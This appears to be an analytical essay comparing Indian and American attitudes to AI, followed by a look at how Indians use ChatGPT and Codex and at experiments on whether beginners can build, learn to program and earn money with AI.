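Indians and Americans differ far more in how much they trust their own country to regulate AI than in how they feel about it. In Pew's survey, 89 per cent of Indians trusted India to regulate AI effectively, the highest share in the survey, including 71 per cent who had a lot of trust. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted the United States to do so. Ipsos found a similar gap in 2025, with 65 per cent of Indians trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI gives the American figure as 31 per cent, the lowest of any country surveyed.

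Trust also helps explain differences between other countries. Across the countries in Poushter and colleagues' report, the correlation between trust in one's own country to regulate AI and the share of people with a view who are mainly concerned is about −0.5. (A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that concern fell in a straight line as trust rose.) Ten extra points of trust go with about three fewer points of concern. India's 45-point lead over the United States in trust would predict about 14 points less concern, more than half of the actual 25-point gap. Leaving India out of the calculation hardly changes the result.

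Trust is therefore the best of these explanations, but the calculation doesn't show that trust makes people calmer. People who like AI may assume that their government can manage it, or national pride may make people both calmer and more trusting. Only 46 per cent of Indians had heard of AI, so at least 43 per cent of Indian adults trusted their country to regulate something they hadn't reported hearing of. They were presumably expressing confidence in India or its government rather than a view of its AI rules. That confidence might still make them calmer about a new technology. Australia is a reason not to rely too much on this explanation, because 65 per cent of Australians trusted their country on AI and 49 per cent were still mainly concerned.

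### Jobs

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In August 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI reports that 64 per cent expected fewer jobs and only 5 per cent expected more. By this summer, the share expecting fewer had risen to 71 per cent, according to ThePrint, and it was 73 per cent among adults under 30. The share expecting more was still 5 per cent.

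If people worry about AI because they think it could do their work, concern should be higher in countries with many office jobs. Southern (2026) notes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than those in middle-income ones. ThePrint also reported that Goldman Sachs considers India less exposed to AI job risks than other countries.

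South Korea and Japan again fit this explanation poorly, since both have many office workers but people in neither country are very worried. Exposure may matter more when losing a job also means losing health insurance, as it often does in the United States. This is a guess, and Canada counts against it, because Canadians have public health care and 45 per cent of them were mainly concerned.

Comparing Indians with one another would be a better test. If exposure matters, an Indian call-centre worker should be more worried than an Indian farmer with the same opinion of the government. The 14-point rise in nervousness that Ipsos found in 2025 may be a sign of this, because its samples lean towards the towns where India's office jobs are. But Ipsos doesn't seem to have found the same rise among affluent Indians in 2026, and some of them must have the most exposed jobs.

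### Awareness

Indians' low awareness of AI explains why so many of them gave no answer much better than it explains why the others were calm. Across Pew's 25 countries, people tended to be more worried where more of them had heard a lot about AI. The correlation is about 0.36 when everyone is counted, but only about 0.2 when the count is limited to people who expressed a view. With so few countries, a correlation of 0.2 could easily be chance.

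Within countries, however, people who have heard more about AI are often more excited about it. In South Korea, 39 per cent of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19 per cent of those who had heard a little. So Indians won't necessarily become as worried as Americans as they learn more. This pattern doesn't show that information creates enthusiasm either, because young, educated people who already like technology are the most likely to read about AI.

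### A survey that could settle it

A decisive survey would choose people at random in both countries and interview them in the same way. In India that probably means interviewing people at home, in many languages. In the United States it would mean paying for home visits too, or at least testing how much a visit changes the answers. Before describing AI, interviewers would ask whether people had heard of it and whether they used it. Half of each sample could get Pew's question and the other half Ipsos's two statements, which would show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

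The Indian sample would have to be large. If 13 per cent of Indians use ChatGPT each week, a survey of 1,000 people would include only about 130 users, and a percentage based on 130 people has a margin of error of nearly 9 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would require about 1,000 users, which means nearly 8,000 interviews.

Words like "concerned" may also mean different things in Hindi and English, or to people who are more or less willing to complain. Researchers can correct for this by asking everyone to rate how worried the same imaginary person is. Suppose Meera likes using a chatbot for her homework but thinks her brother may lose his job to it. If Indians call Meera slightly worried and Americans call her very worried, some of the national gap comes from how people use the scale.

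Gallup may soon come closest to this. Its 2026 World Poll asks about awareness, use and attitudes in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft. Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question clear in one country can confuse people in another because awareness of AI is so uneven. Researchers could also separate the effects of wealth, growth and trust much better with more than 140 countries than with 25.

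The most useful comparison for Altman's claim would be between Indians and Americans who use ChatGPT every week and have similar jobs, ages and education. If the Indians are still only half as likely to be mainly concerned about AI, there is a real difference in attitude for him to explain. If the difference shrinks to a few percentage points, the national gap mostly reflects the two countries' different mixes of jobs, ages and education.

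## What Indian users do with ChatGPT, and whether beginners can build with it

Altman's explanation depends on Indians making things with AI. On *Figuring Out*, he talked about "builder energy" and told a story about a young Indian user. The story is very hard to check because no published account appears to identify this person or establish which OpenAI tool they used, what they made with it, or whether anyone paid for it.

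Altman's August 2025 remark about a young Indian building a start-up with GPT-5 was a prediction, though Business Today (2025) also reported his view that one person can now achieve things that "previously took decades of experience or large teams". A real user who had built a start-up this way would be better evidence, but how much better depends on the missing details.

The story would be far more relevant to Altman's argument about the "idea guy" who can't code if the user had never written code. If the user was a computer science graduate who finished an app in a weekend instead of a month, the story would only show a gain for a programmer. It would also matter whether the app had paying customers and how much help the user got from someone who works in software.

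*'Revenge Of The Idea Guys'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Altman also thinks AI could make one-person companies more practical by managing tasks across several parts of a business, as well as coding. A user who built an app but couldn't find customers or sort out the taxes would have tested only part of that idea.

### One story among 100 million users

Even a fully documented story would show only that such a success is possible. India had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February. Even if only one in 10,000 of them had built something impressive, there would still be more than 10,000 such stories.

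If each of n users succeeds independently with probability p, the expected number of successes is n × p, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table applies this to 100 million users.

| Success rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 million | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |

Altman could almost certainly find a success story whether one user in ten succeeds or one in 10,000, so hearing one should barely change anyone's estimate of the success rate. The story would be stronger evidence if he had met the user by chance, but the head of OpenAI is much more likely to hear from people whose projects worked.

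The success rate should also be a share of the people who tried to build something, so someone who only asked ChatGPT for a recipe shouldn't count as a failure. If a researcher asked 200 randomly chosen Indians who had tried to make an app with AI, and 20 had a working one, the success rate would be about 10 per cent, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. It would be hard to learn as much from selected success stories, however many there were.

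### What Indians ask ChatGPT to do

The broadest evidence comes from a study of India that OpenAI published in February 2026 as part of Signals, its series of aggregated data on consumer use. The study's charts run from July 2024 to November 2025, the month OpenAI began giving away ChatGPT Go. India's weekly users have roughly doubled since then, and the new users may use ChatGPT quite differently from earlier users.

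OpenAI says it protects users with techniques that include differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's records. A randomized method M satisfies the standard definition if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, for example, adding one person's records can make a result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely, and random noise would typically change a count of people by about 10. OpenAI's India study doesn't give its ε, but the choice of whom and what to count almost certainly matters much more.

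| Measure | India | World |
|---|---|---|
| Messages related to work | about 35% | about 30% |
| Messages from users aged 18 to 24 | just under half | about a third |
| Use of the data analysis tool by Plus and Pro subscribers | about 4 times the global median | – |
| Use of Codex by Plus and Pro subscribers | about 3 times the global median | – |

Most ChatGPT messages in India were about work until early 2025, when non-work messages overtook them. This suggests that most of the recent growth came from other uses, though the number of work messages may also have grown. For example, if total messages tripled while work's share fell from 55 to 35 per cent, the number of work messages would still have nearly doubled.

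Among messages unrelated to work, a little over 35 per cent ask for practical guidance (including help with learning), roughly 20 per cent seek information, and nearly a fifth are about writing. At work, Indians mostly want help with writing and technical problems. About 45 per cent of work conversations ask ChatGPT to do something, such as draft a document or write code, rather than answer a question. If the same share applies to messages, about 16 per cent of all Indian messages are requests for work tasks. Many of these must be for emails and reports, so only a small minority of messages can be about making software for work. Hobby projects would add some, and one message can start a large project.

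India's slightly higher share of work messages is more impressive than it looks, because its users are so young and homework presumably doesn't count as work. If 25 per cent of young Indian users' messages were about work, for instance, the share among older users would have to be about 45 per cent to produce the overall figure.

OpenAI describes the share of messages from 18- to 24-year-olds as broadly consistent with under-25s making up 40 per cent of India's population. This is a poor comparison, because most Indians under 25 are children, whom the study's age groups leave out. People aged 18 to 24 are only about a sixth of Indian adults, so they send nearly three times as many messages as their share of the adult population would suggest. They could still be less than half of users. If each sent twice as many messages as an older user, they would send half of all messages while making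 up a third of users. Users also report their own ages, and some under 18 may claim to be older.

Men may also be over-represented. A little under 60 per cent of Indian users whose names OpenAI could classify have typically masculine names, although the gap has been closing. Worldwide, people with typically feminine names send slightly more than half of all messages.

The Codex figure covers only people on the Plus and Pro plans, which makes it weaker evidence of "builder energy" than it seems. Plus costs $20 a month, which is a lot for most Indians, so those who buy it are especially likely to earn a living with it. An American with the same subscription may use it only for fun. Comparing subscribers in the two countries would therefore set a highly selected group of Indians against a much less selected group of Americans.

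The global median is also easy to exceed for a country with a huge software industry. OpenAI gives no American figure, so the United States could be at three times the median as well, or five times. Among India's paying users, those in Telangana and Karnataka use ChatGPT for coding the most. Those states contain Hyderabad and Bengaluru, the country's two main technology hubs, which suggests that many of these users are professional programmers or are training to be, since complete beginners would probably be more spread out.

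Subscribers may also differ from other Indians in how much they use voice. India was above the global median for every tool OpenAI measured except Voice Mode, yet in October Raji described Indian use as audio-first. Perhaps free users speak to ChatGPT more than programmers do, or perhaps habits changed during the year.

The study leaves out company plans, so it probably understates business use, as OpenAI acknowledges. OpenAI's later country rankings by messages per person don't help much here, because a country can rank high when its students ask many homework questions. The share of all users in each country who use Codex every week would be a much better indicator of building.

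### A billion pictures

Rediff's *ChatGPT Image Generation Crosses 1 Billion Milestone In India* (2026) reports that Indians used ChatGPT to create more than a billion pictures in the first 27 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in India in April. If user growth was steady, India had about 125 million weekly users by the middle of May, so that is about eight pictures each.

Popular prompts included "Underwater Portrait", "Chibi Sticker Pack" and "Fashion Studio Portrait". OpenAI connected the trend to "creator culture, fashion, fandoms, and digital identity" rather than traditional productivity. Some people must have made money from their pictures, since a small clothes shop can use them instead of hiring a photographer. Most pictures were probably made for fun. That isn't what Altman means by building, but it may explain more of ChatGPT's growth in India than start-ups do.

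### Codex in India

In February, Altman called India the fastest-growing market for Codex in the world, according to *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs*. He cited a fourfold rise in two weeks but gave no starting number. Growth that fast cannot last long. If Codex had begun with 10,000 weekly users in India and kept doubling every week, it would have had 164 million after 14 weeks, more than the number of Indians using ChatGPT at the time.

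A change in access probably explains much of the burst. OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex at the start of February and, for a limited time, opened Codex to free and Go users. India had an unusually large number of Go users because of the free year. Many of them may have tried Codex once out of curiosity, which would have been enough to count them as weekly users.

Raji told Business Standard in October that Codex was still growing among Indian start-ups and large companies, and that people other than developers now use it. He said Indian delivery companies had reported positive results, but OpenAI had not yet published the case studies. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether "positive" means lower costs, faster deliveries or more satisfied engineers.

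His best-documented example of spread beyond programmers is OpenAI itself. Nearly all its staff have adopted Codex since February, including the finance and legal teams. But lawyers at OpenAI have free access to the tool and work with the people who built it, advantages a shopkeeper in Kanpur lacks. Raji also measured OpenAI's productivity gains partly by the rise in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. More pull requests can mean more useful software, or just more code for someone to check.

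Larger Indian companies are already building products with OpenAI's technology. Raji mentioned JioHotstar, a streaming service that uses voice AI to answer viewers' questions about particular overs in a cricket match. This is a good example of AI in a product designed for Indians, but JioHotstar has plenty of engineers and could presumably have built something similar without a coding agent.

Singh said business use was growing but, as EconoTimes notes, gave no number of customers or deployments. He said adoption by companies depends partly on trust, security and confidence in returns on investment. A beginner selling software to those companies will have to satisfy them on the same points.

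### Developers and new firms

Outside data show that the number of Indians who write software is growing quickly. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, reported in its 2025 annual review that more than five million people in India had joined in a year, about 14 per cent of its new users and more than in any other country. That share is unremarkable for India's population, since India has a larger share of the world's people outside China, but it is more remarkable given that many Indians have no computer. However, people can open a GitHub account in a few minutes without writing any code, and the figure doesn't distinguish beginners whom AI encouraged from students who joined for a course.

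New firms are a better sign of building, because founding one takes some effort. The Indian government had recognized more than 200,000 start-ups by the end of 2025, roughly 44,000 in that year. These numbers aren't comparable to the three million businesses Americans formed in the first half of 2026. India's scheme is voluntary and limited to young companies that meet its tests of innovation or growth, whereas the American count includes hairdressers and plumbers. Recognition also brings tax benefits, so the total can rise simply because more founders apply.

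Neither source shows how many of these people would have started without AI. Experiments are better suited to that question because researchers can randomly choose who gets AI.

### Can beginners finish the job?

A beginner can finish a programming task with AI, but the program may stop working a month later, nobody may want to buy it, or the beginner may learn nothing from making it.

There is strong evidence that AI helps people finish tasks. In 2024, Emma Wiles, Lisa Krayer and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Boston University and OpenAI published an experiment with about 480 BCG consultants. The researchers gave some of them ChatGPT and compared everyone's work with that of BCG's data scientists. On one task, writing code to clean and combine datasets, consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than those without it. With ChatGPT, even consultants who had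 never written code reached 84 per cent of the data scientists' average score.

These were complete beginners at coding, so the result clearly supports Altman's "idea guy" argument. But they were also highly educated people who solve problems for a living, and they were working on a short task that someone else had defined. They were much further from matching the data scientists on a second task, making predictions from data, which ChatGPT couldn't do well by itself.

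Today's models are far better and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A beginner with Codex in 2026 can therefore probably complete much more than those consultants could, if they can explain what they want and tell whether they got it. The second may be harder, because a fee calculator for a tuition centre can look right and still charge the wrong amount when a pupil joins halfway through the month.

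Children can finish more with AI too. In 2023, Majeed Kazemitabaar and colleagues at the University of Toronto reported on 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 who were learning the programming language Python. Half could use an early OpenAI model, also called Codex. That half completed 15 per cent more of the code-writing tasks than the others, and their scores were 1.8 times as high.

### Do they learn to program?

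Doing the coding task with ChatGPT did not improve the consultants' results on a later test of coding knowledge, but one short task may be too little to expect any improvement.

The children in Toronto did slightly better than the others on a test a week later, which everyone took without AI. The difference could easily have been chance, but AI doesn't seem to have harmed their learning. They had to change existing code by hand between the writing tasks, which may have helped them understand what the model had written.

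In a more recent experiment, published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic studied 52 mostly junior programmers who had used Python regularly for at least a year. The programmers completed two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half of them could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz without the assistant. Those who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average, and the others scored 67 per cent. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

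Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over the whole job typically scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked for explanations scored 65 per cent or more. The researchers didn't assign people to these habits, so the more curious programmers may simply have been better at learning. The exact percentages are also not very reliable, because the 52 participants were split into several groups.

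These people already knew how to program and were new only to one library. It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger for someone who had never programmed. A complete beginner has more to learn and could miss more of it by using AI, but without AI might have given up and learned nothing.

This matters for India because so many of its users are students. OpenAI's Raghav Gupta told Dhruvaraj that students' use of AI should be judged by "whether students learn better because of it", not by how much they use it. He also said students will still need strong foundations in subjects like mathematics and computational thinking, because AI can give plausible but wrong answers. By Gupta's measure, a student who submits a working program but can't explain it has not gained much, even though OpenAI would count an active user and several coding messages.

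As long as the software works, Altman could reasonably reply that the "idea guy" doesn't need to learn programming, just as a restaurant owner doesn't need to know how to build an oven.

### Making something that lasts

Software needs repairs. A phone company updates its operating system, a payment service changes its rules, or a customer types a name in Tamil and the form crashes. Suppose something serious breaks in any given month with probability b, and the owner manages to fix it with probability r. The chance that the product survives for m months is then

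(1 − b × (1 − r))ᵐ.

If a product has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each month, an owner who can fix half of all breakdowns has a 54 per cent chance of keeping it running for a year, while one who can fix nine in ten has an 89 per cent chance. The breakdown and repair rates are invented, but they show how a modest difference in repair skills can determine which products last.

Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap between their two groups on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. This may be a problem for beginners who rely on AI, though they can also ask it to fix errors. Current coding agents are good at this when the app's owner notices the problem and can describe it, but they help less with problems nobody notices, such as a security hole that exposes customers' phone numbers without affecting how the app works.

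The longest gap between making something and the final test in these experiments was a few weeks, so they can't show how many products that beginners build with AI survive for a year.

### Earning from it

The closest test of the business half of Altman's argument comes from Kenya, which, like India, is a lower-income country with many small firms. Nicholas Otis and colleagues randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to receive either an AI mentor on WhatsApp, based on GPT-4, or a standard business guide. The researchers then tracked the firms' revenues and profits for several months.

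On average, the mentor made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by roughly 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been struggling did about 8 to 10 per cent worse. The researchers suggest that the weaker owners may have asked about harder problems, or may have been worse at choosing which of the mentor's suggestions to follow. Advice to cut prices, for example, can easily ruin a shop with thin margins.

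The mentor only gave advice and couldn't write software or run an advertising campaign. A current model would give better advice and could carry out much of it, so the average effect might now be positive. But better models wouldn't necessarily help the weaker owners most. If those owners struggle to know which advice suits their business, an AI that carries out their bad decisions faster could make things worse.

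Altman wants to fund people who deeply understand their users, and the Kenyan results suggest that he is right to. They give less support to the idea that AI will make up for a lack of business sense. Otis and colleagues found the losses only because they followed the struggling owners as well as the successful ones. Some Kenyan shopkeepers' profits rose after they talked to an AI, and a podcast anecdote about one of them would not have shown the losses.
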